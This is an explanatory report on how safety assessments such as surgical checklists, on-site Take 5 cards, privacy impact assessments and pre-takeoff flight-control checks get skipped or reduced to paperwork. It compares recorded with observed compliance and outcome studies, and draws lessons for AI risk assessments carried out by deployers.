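# Why safety assessments go unused or become compliance theater, and what this predicts for AI risk assessments by deployers

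## What does it mean for a safety assessment to go unused or become theater?

A safety assessment is any prescribed procedure for finding and reducing risks before or during an activity. Surgical teams go through a checklist before an operation, construction crews write down the hazards of a job, and organizations that hold personal data work out how a new use of it could affect people. Governments have begun to require similar assessments from organizations that use artificial intelligence (AI). In the older fields, researchers have found that people often skip the procedure or complete only its visible parts, usually the record, without doing the work that should reduce the risk. Completing the record without that work is compliance theater. What the new AI assessments can achieve depends a good deal on whether compliance theater comes mainly from the burden of the procedures or from the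 incentives of the people who carry them out.

*Should We Cut the Cards?* (2022), a six-month study, reports an example from a construction project. Workers carried booklets of "Take 5" cards, a common name for the short written risk assessment that a worker completes on site just before a task. The front of each card had 11 tick-box items, and the back had a table for hazards and controls, the measures that keep a hazard from hurting someone. The researcher found completed cards with future dates lying around the canteen. One worker had filled in a whole booklet ahead of time. A truck operator wrote all three of the day's cards each morning because the job's hazards hardly varied. Another worker joked, "Do you want to see me do one blind?" In some crews, one person wrote the cards for everybody, and the researcher never saw the others pay attention to what the cards said.

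Not all of this was deceit, and the truck operator's list of hazards may well have been right. But the point of the exercise was to look at the site, and a worker filling out next week's card in the canteen can't see what the site will look like then.

### Checklists, hazard analyses and privacy assessments

A checklist is a short list of known steps that people confirm at a fixed moment. The World Health Organization introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. Its manual, WHO (2009), places 19 items at three points: before anesthesia ("sign-in"), before the first incision ("time-out") and before the patient leaves the room ("sign-out"). One person, often a nurse, leads the team through the items aloud and can stop the team from proceeding until it has settled each one. Several answers should change what the team does next. If the patient could lose more than half a litre of blood,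 the team should place two large intravenous lines or a central line before the incision. If the airway looks difficult, anesthesia should wait until the right equipment and a capable assistant are at the bedside. The checks were quick when *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) timed a 28-item local version on video in 45 gynecological operations in Copenhagen. The median sign-in took 1.8 minutes, and the median time-out and sign-out took 0.7 minutes each.

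A hazard analysis is more open-ended. It is a structured search for ways a task or system could cause harm, and for controls against them, so nobody knows at the outset what the finished document will contain. Engineers do this in teams, over many meetings, while they can still change the design. The Take 5 card is a very small hazard analysis that the worker or a teammate does alone and on the spot. It should change the plan for the next few hours, perhaps by adding a barrier or switching to a different tool. The name suggests it takes five minutes, but one older worker took 30, including interruptions.

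A privacy impact assessment (PIA) examines how a project's use of personal data could affect people. *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues, 2024) adopts a definition in which the assessment includes remedial action, begins at the earliest possible stage of a project and continues after launch. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a version of it, the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), wherever a use of data is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Under Utrecht University's *Data Protection Impact Assessment* guidance, a researcher planning a study works through the design and its risks with a privacy officer, sends the result to the university's data protection officer for advice, and may then have to redesign the study. The time this work takes is harder to estimate than in surgery, but the length of the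 finished documents gives a rough indication. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2020), which oversees the EU's own institutions, collected 17 finished DPIAs from them. They ran from five to 55 pages, and the supervisor thought five pages too few for a meaningful assessment.

### The steps from rule to reduced harm

Any of these procedures can prevent a harm only if six steps all happen in order. People have to recognize that the situation calls for an assessment, start it, and complete it. The assessment has to address the harms that could really occur and change a decision, and people have to put the resulting control in place.

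An organization can fail to recognize that a project needs an assessment, and the mistake can go unnoticed. In privacy work, this recognition often depends on a threshold test, a preliminary judgment of whether a project needs the full assessment. EU institutions score a project against a list of criteria, and two points normally call for a DPIA. The EDPS describes an institution that was monitoring its staff's health during the COVID-19 pandemic and ticked only one criterion, sensitive data. But the data also covered household members, and the EDPS observed that children among them could well count as vulnerable. It added that symptoms might automatically bar an employee from the premises, which could have met another criterion. Either criterion would have brought the score to two.

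Non-use is when people know of the duty but never start it. In nine of the 45 Copenhagen operations, for example, the team held no sign-out. Partial use is more common in surgery. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 13 compliance studies, found that teams started more than 90% of checklists, but completion varied widely and fell below 50% for the sign-out. False recording is when someone marks a step as done although nobody did it. Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues (2014), in *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anesthetists and concluded that staff often documented the checklist as complete when it was not.

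An assessment can also be finished and honest but address the wrong harm. Several EU institutions with premises on likely routes for political demonstrations wrote DPIAs for their security cameras. The EDPS found that almost all of these DPIAs left out the possibility that the cameras would discourage people from demonstrating, although its guidelines on video surveillance raise that issue.

The last two breaks come after the assessment is written. The researcher on the construction site could see when workers changed their plans, such as when they looked at a site and went back to the workshop for another tool, but never saw them do so in response to a Take 5 card. Workers also commonly wrote down controls that they did not put in place, and used others that they had not written down.

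Organizational researchers call such gaps decoupling. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell distinguish a gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends, and argue that the means–ends gap has become more common and more consequential. Non-use, partial use and false recording are all failures to do what the policy prescribes, so they are policy–practice gaps. Sincere work without effect is a means–ends gap, since people follow the policy without making the harm less likely. Compliance theater is narrower than either gap because it involves pretense, which is absent when an organization openly ignores a rule or a team works hard on the wrong harm. Stricter enforcement may get more assessments done without narrowing a means–ends gap.

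An invented example shows how the losses compound. Suppose that 1,000 cases call for an assessment.

| Step | Share that gets through (invented) | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| Someone recognizes the need | 70% | 700 |
| People complete the assessment | 80% of those | 560 |
| It addresses the right harm | 50% of those | 280 |
| It changes something | 40% of those | 112 |

About 11% of cases benefit (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.112). An auditor could accurately report 56% completion by counting finished forms as a share of all 1,000 cases, or 80% by counting them as a share of only the cases that somebody recognized.

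By the same arithmetic, raising completion from 80% to 100% would lift the share that benefits from 11% to 14%. Raising the share that changes something from 40% to 60% would help more, lifting the share that benefits to nearly 17% without any extra forms. If staff ticked through another 100 forms without doing the work, recorded completion would rise to 66%, but no more people would be protected.

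The table assumes that people always put a control in place once they have decided on it, so 11% is on the high side. It also attributes every change that follows an assessment to the assessment, and does not count the care people take without a form. The construction crews, for example, planned some risky jobs well before they reached the site.

### Ways of measuring, and what each gets wrong

Reading the records is the easiest method. *Improving Compliance With the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* reports an audit at a hospital in Port Sudan that began with 101 operative records and used complete and accurate documentation as its benchmark. A document audit measures recorded completion, the share of cases in which documents mark the procedure as done. On its own, it cannot show whether those marks are true. The records may also lack timing. The electronic record in Copenhagen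 did not store when the team did a check or who was paying attention. Administrative counts can also be too low. When the construction site suspended its cards for a while, management reported zero use, but the researcher came across two cases of workers using them anyway.

Memory and the wish to look conscientious affect what people report about their own behavior. *Overreporting of adherence to hepatitis C direct-acting antiviral therapy* found that among people who inject drugs, average adherence was 95.1% by self-report and 76.0% by an objective measure. The 19-point gap shouldn't be assumed to hold for nurses or engineers, but it is a fair guess that they overreport too.

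Direct observation measures observed completion, the share of cases in which an observer or a recording shows the procedure taking place. But people change their behavior when they know someone is watching, which is called the Hawthorne effect. For hospital hand-washing, where data on this effect are unusually good, *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* cites gaps between open and covert observation of 7 to 16 percentage points in studies before 2009 and 30 to 34 points in later ones. A meta-analysis cited in *Burdens of infection control on healthcare workers* put the effect between −6.9% and 65.3%, a range too wide for a standard correction. The professional guidance in *Strategies to prevent healthcare-associated infections through hand hygiene* therefore advises against using open observation to estimate routine adherence, but still recommends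 it for immediate feedback. Staff also notice covert observers, who tend to see some shifts and wards more than others.

Several people can review the same recording, but someone still has to decide what counts as a completed item. Møller and colleagues counted an item only if a team member said it aloud at the right time. By that rule, the check of the pulse oximeter, which tracks the patient's oxygen, counted as done in one of 45 operations, although staff had been doing it silently. Teams counted sponges and instruments aloud in every operation, but often too early to qualify. The study's overall result, 47% of items completed on video against 89% in the records, therefore doesn't separate omitted checks from silent or early ones. Audio is easier to introduce than video, which many physicians resist, but Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* notes that audio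 may miss body language.

Outcome data, such as infections or injuries, come closest to measuring what people care about, but they are the hardest to interpret because serious harm is rare and has many causes. Eight of the 45 Copenhagen patients were readmitted to hospital within 30 days. Their teams had covered about the same share of sign-in and time-out items as the average, but eight patients are too few to draw a conclusion from. *Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) distinguishes activities meant to manage safety from the actual prevention of injury, and argues that evidence of the activity takes the place of evidence of prevention, which is extremely difficult to obtain.

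Privacy harms are even harder to measure. If someone stays home from a demonstration because of a camera, no hospital register records it. Only four of the 45 studies of privacy impact assessments in practice that Iwaya and colleagues gathered were quantitative.

### Workload, usability and who holds the information

Workload is the time, attention and coordination that a procedure requires on top of the other work due at that moment, so counting only the minutes understates it. The Copenhagen sign-in was short, but it came while staff were preparing their own equipment, colleagues were walking in and out, and the patient was arriving. Getting them all to stop at once was the hard part. The worker who needed 30 minutes for a Take 5 card also kept others waiting.

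Usability is how easily the intended users can carry out a procedure correctly with the form, instructions and information they have. Even a short form can be hard to use correctly. The Take 5 booklet prompted workers to consider whether they had appropriate protective equipment, which helps only those who already know what is appropriate. Slow readers and writers took longest to complete the cards and objected to them most strongly, so poor usability added to their workload. One data protection officer told EDPS that colleagues found risks to people's "rights and freedoms" hard to grasp because they saw no immediate connection between processing data and harming anyone, a problem that more time alone would not have solved.

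The information needed to assess an AI system's risks is often split between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work. For example, a software company (the provider) might sell a program that ranks job applicants, and a hospital (the deployer) might use it to hire nurses. The hospital knows who applies, how its recruiters use the rankings and what happens to applicants near the bottom. To assess the program's risks, it also needs to know how the company built and tested the program, which it doesn't know at the outset.

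## How often are checklists recorded as done but not done, and does it matter?

Surgery has the best evidence because hospitals keep a record of each patient's checklist, which researchers can compare with what they see in the operating room. The WHO checklist has three stages. At sign-in, staff confirm the patient's identity and review allergies, the airway and the risk of bleeding. At time-out, the whole team stops, people introduce themselves, and the surgeon and anesthesia staff say what could go wrong. At sign-out, the team confirms the sponge and instrument counts, checks specimen labels and discusses the patient's recovery. A nurse can tick the boxes for all three stages even if none of these conversations takes place.

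### Records and observation in surgery

Brown, Bermingham and colleagues (2021), in *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!*, found the widest gap between recorded and observed compliance. Patient notes at their hospital showed 100% compliance with the checklist, but auditors who watched operations saw 3.5%. Part of the gap may be due to a strict standard, since a team that misses one item can fail the whole checklist, but a manager who relied on the notes would have seen no sign of missed items.

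The hospital, in Adelaide, South Australia, then replaced the paper form with a reusable laminated one, ran an education and marketing campaign for all the professions involved, coached particular staff, and kept adjusting the process in response to staff comments. Over four rounds of changes and five observed audits, Brown and colleagues saw compliance rise from 3.5% to 63%. Staff reported that the new checklist fitted easily into their work and that they felt it made patients safer. Because one hospital made the changes as a package, without a comparison group, the effect of the coaching can't be separated from that of the laminated form. Some of the rise may also be the Hawthorne effect, if staff came to expect the auditors. But the old method of auditing the notes could not have detected a real improvement, because the notes already showed 100% compliance.

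The checklist is mandatory in the UK, and hospital audits had shown high compliance. Pickering and colleagues (2013), in *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist*, observed 294 operations in five UK hospitals. Teams attempted a time-out in 257 of them (87.4%) but a sign-out in only 26 (8.8%). The whole team was present at 199 of the 257 time-outs, and people took an active part in 187. Teams covered all the information in 141, which is 48% of the 294 operations.

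The hospitals attempted a time-out in 42% to 100% of their operations, and the share of time-outs with complete information ranged from 15% to 83%. The four surgical specialties did not differ in how often they attempted the checks, so Pickering and colleagues attributed the variation to the culture of particular hospitals. That may not hold everywhere, since Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, found differences between specialties in 854 observations from ten hospitals that had reported the checklist as standard practice.

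In the Copenhagen video study, 47% of checklist items were seen completed on video, but 89% were recorded as completed. The study also compared the video with the records item by item.

| Item | Operations in which the record marks it done (of 45) | Operations in which the video shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity | 39 | 45 |
| Risk of airway problems | 32 | 15 |
| Need for antibiotics | 31 | 5 |
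| Risk of heavy blood loss | 31 | 2 |
| Team introductions | 43 | 3 |

Møller and colleagues counted only what someone said aloud at the right time, so some of the gap reflects their strictness. For example, when teams discussed how to position the patient, they generally did so before anesthesia and never at the time-out, where the checklist puts it. The gap in introductions is harder to explain this way, because people can't introduce themselves silently. The records also show a sign-out in 42 operations, but the video shows one in only 36, so at least six records describe a sign-out that did not happen when it should have. Staff also failed to record some checks they had done. Every team confirmed the patient's identity aloud, but in six cases nobody ticked the box.

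At this hospital, the checklist appears only on a computer screen, and only the circulating nurse, who assists from outside the sterile area, can tick the items. In 14 operations, the nurse left many of the sign-in items blank, mainly those for the anesthesia team. The blood loss item was blank in all 14 and ticked in all of the other 31. Plausibly, some nurses recorded only what they had heard, while others ticked items regardless. The nurse also depends on answers from colleagues who may not be there, and the gynecologists joined the sign-in for only two of the 45 operations.

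The results depend heavily on what researchers count. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* reviewed 26 studies, half on compliance and half on staff attitudes, and reported completion rates from under 30% to 85%. The study with 85% completion found only 54% accuracy when observers watched. Sign-out rates ranged from 2% to 47%. Teams usually confirmed the patient and the procedure, but in one American study they identified the team members in only 10% of cases. Two of the studies reported adherence above 90% after staff training, so low completion is not inevitable.

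*Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* found the checklist form in the patient's chart in 93% of gynecological cases, but staff had ticked every item in only 22%. An auditor could find this gap without observing surgery, but only by reading the forms as well as counting them.

The smallest gap comes from an American hospital that had reported 97.6% compliance. Audio recordings there showed a precisely executed checklist 73.6% of the time, according to Patient Safety Solutions. The gap between recorded and observed completion ranges from 24 percentage points at this hospital to more than 96 in Adelaide, so no standard correction can estimate observed completion from the records.

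### Flight-control checks before takeoff

Aircraft record the movement of their control surfaces, so analysts can measure how often pilots do one pre-takeoff check without relying on ticked checklists or observers. Pilots move the elevators, ailerons and rudder, which steer the aircraft, as far as they will go in each direction. The surfaces won't move if the gust lock, which protects them from wind while the aircraft is parked, is still on.

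On May 31, 2014, two pilots at Bedford, Massachusetts, tried to take off in a Gulfstream G-IV with the gust lock on. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and burned, and all seven people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015) that the pilots had not checked the controls. Data from the aircraft's recorder showed that they had skipped a complete check before 98% of their previous 175 takeoffs.

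The pilots knew how to do the check. A contract pilot who had flown with the captain a few times some years earlier said the captain did the full check before each of those flights. The company's manual required pilots to complete every checklist and threatened dismissal for willful disregard of procedures, but the chief pilot, who had to enforce the rule, was one of the two people breaking it. Outside auditors passed the company in 2012 after confirming that its checklists matched the manufacturer's and that the pilots used checklists properly in their annual simulator tests. The auditors did not watch a flight because none was scheduled during the audit. The NTSB thought an observed flight might not have exposed the habit either, presumably because pilots would behave as they did in the simulator if an auditor were on board.

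Both pilots had died, so the investigators had little direct evidence of why the crew skipped the check. Drawing on earlier research, they suggested "procedural drift", in which a crew repeats a check for years without finding a fault, comes to see it as less important and finally drops it. Two pilots who fly only with each other are especially prone to this, because no newcomer is there to expect the standard routine. Skipping the check had not led to a crash until the evening when someone also forgot the lock.

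Gulfstream had designed a second safeguard to stop the throttles from moving beyond 6 degrees while the lock was on, which would have kept the aircraft from picking up any real speed. On nine other G-IVs, however, investigators could push the throttles three to four times that far. The Federal Aviation Administration had certified the system based on a review of engineering drawings, and nobody had tested whether it worked.

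At the investigators' request, the industry's trade association, NBAA, looked for the same omission on other flights. Its report, *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016), covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft from 2013 to 2015. Crews made only a partial check before 15.62% of the flights and no check before 2.03%. The Bedford pilots were an extreme case, but incomplete checks were common. The true rate may well be higher, because only about 1% of business aircraft operators had a program for monitoring flight data, and operators who volunteer for monitoring are probably more careful than the rest.

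News of the crash had little effect on compliance, even though the crash showed pilots what the check is for. Before the accident, crews omitted the check entirely on 2.80% of flights. Afterwards the average dropped to 1.47%, but by December 2015 the monthly rate was back to about 2%. The rate of partial checks did not change significantly. Overall, the share of flights without a complete check was 17.66% up to the final accident report and 17.58% in the three months after it.

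The Bedford case shows that skipping a check can kill, but not how often it does. An older study cited by the NTSB examined ten takeoff accidents. Six involved checklists that crews had not started or had performed inadequately, and one of those six involved locked controls. The study covered only accidents, so it leaves out the flights on which a crew skipped a check and landed safely. Harm is far more common in surgery, so researchers have been able to compare outcomes directly.

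### Three studies of complications and deaths

The surgical safety checklist owes its reputation largely to one study. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients treated before and after the checklist was introduced at hospitals in eight countries, including Tanzania, India and the United States. Complications fell by more than a third and deaths by nearly half. The UK's National Health Service began a nationwide program within weeks of publication, and the WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year.

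A much larger test came from Ontario, which required hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared 109,341 operations before adoption with 106,370 after it, in 101 hospitals. Reported compliance across the province never fell below 98% after June 2010, but deaths and complications hardly differed between the two periods.

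In the third study, Haugen and colleagues (2015) ran a stepped-wedge trial in two Norwegian hospitals. In this design, every unit eventually adopts the checklist, but in random order, so units that haven't yet switched serve as a comparison for those that have. Complications fell sharply, and the average hospital stay fell from 7.8 days to 7.0. The fall in deaths was too small to distinguish from chance. Haugen (2018) presented the Norwegian figures below at a meeting in Madrid.

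| Study | Operations | Complications, before and after | Deaths, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, eight hospitals | about 7,800 | 11.0%, 7.0% | 1.5%, 0.8% |
| Urbach and colleagues, 101 hospitals | 215,711 | 3.86%, 3.82% | 0.71%, 0.65% (not significant) |
| Haugen, two hospitals | 5,295 | 19.9%, 12.4% | 1.6%, 1.0% (not significant) |

The complication rates are not comparable across the rows. Ontario's rate is a fifth of Norway's, partly because 61% of its patients went home the same day and partly because the researchers used administrative data, which are less reliable for complications than a review of patients' charts. The less reliable data could have hidden an improvement. Administrative data are much more reliable for deaths, so the Ontario study's result on mortality deserves more weight than its result on complications.

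The checklist may still have reduced deaths in Ontario, even though the result was not statistically significant. The best estimate was a 9% reduction in the odds of death, with a 95% confidence interval from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. The drop in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65%, if real, comes to about 64 fewer deaths among the 106,370 patients in the later period. That would be worth a few minutes of talk per operation, but it is far less than the halving that the eight-hospital study had led people to expect.

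### Why complete checklists go with survival

If unperformed checklists explain the Ontario result, patients whose teams complete every item should do better than the rest. At a Dutch hospital that made the checklist mandatory, teams fully completed it in 39% of operations, and those patients did do better. Urbach and colleagues report that, compared with before the checklist was introduced, the odds of death were 0.23 times as high for patients with a complete checklist, 1.16 times as high with a partly completed one, and 1.57 times as high with none.

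The last of these figures is a reason to doubt the first. Patients without a checklist had 57% higher odds of death than earlier patients, even though they received roughly the same care. They must have been sicker to begin with, and the patients with complete checklists must have been healthier.

Urgency could produce that sorting. A team has time for every item before a planned morning operation but may go straight to the incision when a patient is bleeding at night. In the gynecological study mentioned above, the form was missing from the chart more often after night shifts. A death can also cause an incomplete checklist, because a patient who dies on the table never reaches the sign-out.

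A hypothetical example shows how large this illusion can be. A hospital performs 9,000 planned operations with a 0.2% risk of death and 1,000 emergency operations with a 4.5% risk, about the risk emergency patients faced in Ontario. Teams complete the checklist in 80% of the planned operations and 40% of the emergencies, and it has no effect on deaths. About 32 of the 7,600 patients with complete checklists would die (0.4%), compared with about 31 of the other 2,400 (1.3%), so the death rate would be three times as high without a complete checklist.

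Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as age and urgency. In the Dutch study, adjustment moved the ratio for complete checklists from 0.23 to 0.44, the figure that *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* cites. Much of the apparent benefit therefore came from differences between patients. Some of the remaining benefit may also have causes other than the checklist, because hospital data don't capture everything a surgeon sees, and a team that is careful about its checklist is probably careful about other things. Bias can also make thorough teams look worse than they are. In Copenhagen, Møller and colleagues found that teams covered about three percentage points more of the checklist for each extra hour of surgery, and longer operations tend to be riskier.

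Random assignment should remove this problem, but only if researchers keep every patient in their assigned group. A surgeon writing in Physician's Weekly quoted the Norwegian result as 19.9% against 11.5%, which makes the checklist look more effective than the 12.4% in the table does. The 11.5% covers only the 2,263 patients who got the checklist and omits 820 who should have got it.

By subtraction, about 15% of the 820 patients whose teams did not use the checklist after the switch had complications, which is also well below the original 19.9%. Perhaps the teams had picked up better habits that carried over from one operation to the next, or perhaps care in the two hospitals was getting better anyway. Either way, the checklist's use in a particular operation can't account for the whole fall in complications.

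### The dispute over Ontario

Four surgeons debated these results in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019). David Urbach, who led the Ontario study, and Justin Dimick said the checklist was being hyped. Alex Haynes, who led the eight-hospital study, and Atul Gawande, whose team had developed the checklist, disagreed.

Haynes and Gawande thought Ontario had tested a mandate more than the checklist itself. The province required no formal team training, and hospitals reported their own compliance, usually through a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse. They noted that England's early mandate had also produced very high rates of documentation but only patchy use. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* reports the same objection from Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard. Urbach himself co-wrote the interview study by Gagliardi and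 colleagues, in which staff described documenting checklists they had not completed.

A rough calculation suggests that this explanation could be enough. Suppose the checklist reduces deaths by 46% when a team really performs it and has no effect otherwise. Haynes and Gawande give that figure for the eight hospitals. Ontario's 8.5% fall in deaths would then mean that teams really performed the checklist in about 18% of operations, and the confidence interval would allow anything up to about 43%. These percentages are consistent with what observers saw in Adelaide and the UK, though they are far below the reported 98%. The main weakness of the calculation is that it assumes the 46% figure is correct.

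Urbach and Dimick doubted that figure. The eight-hospital study had no control group, surgical deaths were falling over time anyway, and staff may have taken more care because they knew researchers were studying them. Urbach and Dimick also found it implausible that confirming the steps on the list aloud could halve mortality, since modern hospitals already required most of them and nobody had shown that any one of them reduces surgical deaths on its own. This argument is weaker for hospitals where the basic steps were often missing, and some of the eight may have been like that. The original result could be roughly right for such hospitals and still be a poor guide for a well-equipped health system.

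Both sides cited South Carolina, where hospitals could volunteer for a checklist program with coaching and team training. Deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 22% in the hospitals that completed the program, but there was no effect on mortality across the whole state. Haynes and Gawande took the 22% fall as proof that careful implementation works, and pointed out that the hospitals with the largest gains in teamwork also had the largest falls in mortality. Urbach and Dimick again attributed the result to selection, since hospitals that complete such a program are likely to be improving in other ways. Haynes and Gawande conceded that such studies tend to select improving hospitals, but replied that those hospitals need tools too. That is reasonable, but it gives no reason to expect the same result from hospitals that are required to adopt the checklist.

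Scotland provides better evidence that the checklist reduces deaths. During a national safety program that emphasized the checklist, deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 39%, with no such change among patients who had no operation. That comparison makes a general improvement in hospital care an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't separate the checklist's effect from that of the rest of the program.

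Their other two objections to the Ontario study are weaker. One was that three months was too soon to judge. But the researchers left out the first three months after adoption, and they got similar results with longer and shorter periods. The eight-hospital study ran from October 2007 to September 2008, according to Haynes and colleagues, so its large effect must also have appeared within a year. The other objection was that Ontario's figures included many minor outpatient procedures, in which hardly anybody dies. But Urbach and colleagues found that deaths among inpatients alone fell from 1.71% to 1.58%, a reduction of about 8%, which is about the same as for all patients.

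Another result from Ontario counts against the idea that compulsion made the checklist less effective. More than a third of the hospitals started using it in April 2010, shortly before the reporting requirement took effect. If reluctant hospitals had recorded the checklist without doing it properly, those that adopted it earlier, presumably with more enthusiasm, should have done better, but they did not. Early and late adopters may still have performed the checklist equally badly.

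Together, the studies make it very unlikely that a mandate alone would halve deaths. A smaller benefit is plausible, especially for complications and where hospitals train their teams. It is still unknown how much of that benefit patients lose when staff tick the boxes without having the conversation, because the studies that compare complete with incomplete checklists are badly confounded. Ontario could have narrowed the question at little cost by sending observers to a random sample of operations. If the observers had found teams performing the checklist well, the small fall in deaths would have been evidence of how well the checklist itself works. It would have been very little evidence of that if hardly anyone was using the checklist, as Brown and colleagues found in Adelaide.

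## How do workload, timing and layout affect whether a checklist is performed?

In the five UK hospitals that Pickering and colleagues observed, teams attempted a time-out about ten times as often as a sign-out. The same people worked under the same rule on the same patients, so a general dislike of checklists can't explain the difference. Something about the end of an operation makes the check harder to do or easier to skip. Hospitals have tried to fix this by changing when the sign-out happens, who leads it and where the list hangs. Aviation researchers have studied more closely how a trained person misses a single item.

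### What staff are doing at the end of an operation

*Factors that drive team participation in surgical safety checks* found that staff valued the time-out most, probably because it is the one time when the whole team is together with the patient. The sign-out had no such moment, and nurses did its checks at various points while busy with other things. Staff also found its items vague and disagreed about when it should start. In Copenhagen, some teams held no sign-out at all, even though Møller and colleagues counted one held at any time from ten minutes before the surgeon began closing the wound until the patient left the room.

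In *Improving the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist sign-out* (Tully, Ng and colleagues, 2021), observers scored each person's workload during seven vascular operations in Oxford. They used a nine-point scale and treated anyone above 4 as too busy to participate fully. They scored the four minutes around each of three events, which gave 28 minutes per event across the seven operations.

| Event | Minutes (of 28) with the whole team free | Minutes with the surgeon and scrub nurse free |
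|---|---|---|
| Nurses finish the count | 3 | 5 |
| Surgeon finishes closing the wound | 10 | 11 |
| Staff move the patient to a trolley | 2 | 12 |

While staff move the patient, the surgeon and the scrub nurse often have time to talk but their colleagues don't, presumably because the anesthetist is looking after the patient. Even at the best moment, the whole team was free just over a third of the time, so a nurse who calls for a sign-out will usually interrupt somebody. Seven operations are a small sample to base a rule on. Tully and colleagues also cite an earlier study which warned that if the team waits for the wound to close, the senior surgeon may already have left a junior colleague to do the stitching.

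The sign-out is not the weakest stage everywhere. *Insights Into the Assessment of WHO-Recommended Practices Based on Surgical Operations* (2025) reports that it had the highest compliance of the three stages, and attributes this to nurses performing it before they move patients to recovery. *Is the Surgical Safety Checklist successfully conducted?* (Cullati, Le Du and colleagues, 2013) found that teams in Geneva held 99% of both time-outs and sign-outs. But staff confirmed items less often during sign-outs, in 19% to 86% of cases depending on the item, compared with 72% to 100% for time-outs. A hospital can evidently ensure that sign-outs take place and still struggle to get staff to complete them properly.

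### Changing the moment, the leader and the layout

The Oxford team used its workload scores to redesign the sign-out with the vascular department's staff. The circulating nurse now starts it once the surgeon has closed the wound and handed back the needle, before anyone removes the drapes. The nurse has to address the surgeon directly, and the surgeon has to repeat the information aloud. A second part takes place in the recovery room, where the surgeon, scrub nurse and anesthetist discuss the patient's plan and write it down. An orthopedic department in the same hospital trust kept the standard sign-out as a comparison. Observers watched 185 operations in all.

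| | Vascular, before | Vascular, after | Orthopedic, before | Orthopedic, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team took an active part | 21 of 34 | 31 of 34 | 53 of 76 | 19 of 41 |
| Whole team present | 28 of 34 | 34 of 34 | 55 of 76 | 33 of 41 |
| All items completed | 23 of 34 | 29 of 34 | 48 of 76 | 30 of 41 |

The study's main result is that active participation in the vascular department rose from 62% to 91%. But it fell from 70% to 46% in the orthopedic department, where nobody had changed anything. Since participation can shift this much without a new procedure, the vascular gain is weak evidence that the new procedure increased it. Observers also agreed less on participation than on any other measure, and some of them dropped out during the first round.

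Completion rose by 18 points in the vascular department, but with so few operations, this could be chance. Tully and colleagues call the change in the orthopedic department a statistically significant improvement. However, their result matches a test that compares complete, partial and missing sign-outs together, and missing sign-outs also became more common there (from 3 of 76 to 5 of 41). The rise in complete sign-outs alone could easily be chance.

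The new timing may well have helped, since it was based on a direct measurement of who was free. But the department also introduced the surgeon's read-back, which more or less forces one person to take part, and involved staff in the design. The study does not separate the effects of these changes, and the layout of the form played at most a small role.

A much larger gain occurred in Auckland, New Zealand, at one of the eight hospitals in the original WHO study. An audit published in 2011 had found a sign-out in just 2% of operations there, apparently because staff weren't sure when to hold it. The hospital then tied the sign-out to the end of the first count of swabs and instruments. *A prospective, observational study of the effects of implementation strategy on compliance* (Hannam, Glass and colleagues, 2013) found sign-outs in 22% of operations after that change, so a clear cue helped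 somewhat, but most operations still had no sign-out.

In October 2014 the hospital made two more changes at the same time. It hung large posters of the checklist on the operating-room walls, and it divided leadership of the three stages, which a circulating nurse had been leading from a sheet of paper. Anesthesia staff now led the sign-in, surgeons the time-out and nurses the sign-out. An observer returned in January 2015 and watched 111 operations. The table also includes a neighboring hospital that already had a wall-mounted checklist and shared leadership when Hannam and colleagues compared the two hospitals.

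| Hospital | List and leadership | Sign-in held | Time-out held | Sign-out held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO study hospital, 2013 | Paper, nurse leads all stages | 96% | 99% | 22% |
| Same hospital, 2015 | Wall posters, shared | 98% | 99% | 84% |
| Neighboring hospital, 2013 | Wall-mounted, shared | 31% | 48% | 9% |

The posters probably made each stage more complete. Nurses had often recited the paper list from memory, leaving out items and sometimes adding others, which is harder to do when everyone can see the text. Teams went from covering 60% of sign-in items to 92%. The posters are a less convincing reason for the jump in sign-outs, because nurses had already led nearly every time-out without a poster. The nurses mostly credited the shared leadership. Once surgeons and anesthetists were running stages too, nurses felt more comfortable asking them to stop for the sign-out.

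The neighboring hospital also had posters and shared leadership. Its staff paid more attention when a check took place, but its record was worse at every stage, so these two features are not enough. They may work only where the checklist is already routine, as it was at the WHO study hospital after years of audits and discussion. That hospital also consulted each professional group beforehand and had staff on hand to help in the first week. There was no comparison group in 2015, and one person made all the observations.

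Although 84% of sign-outs took place, all three professional groups paid full attention in only a quarter of them. Surgeons usually acknowledged the nurse and went on stitching. The timing may explain this. The Auckland nurses were supposed to begin at the end of the count, which the Oxford measurements showed was one of the worst moments for getting the whole team's attention.

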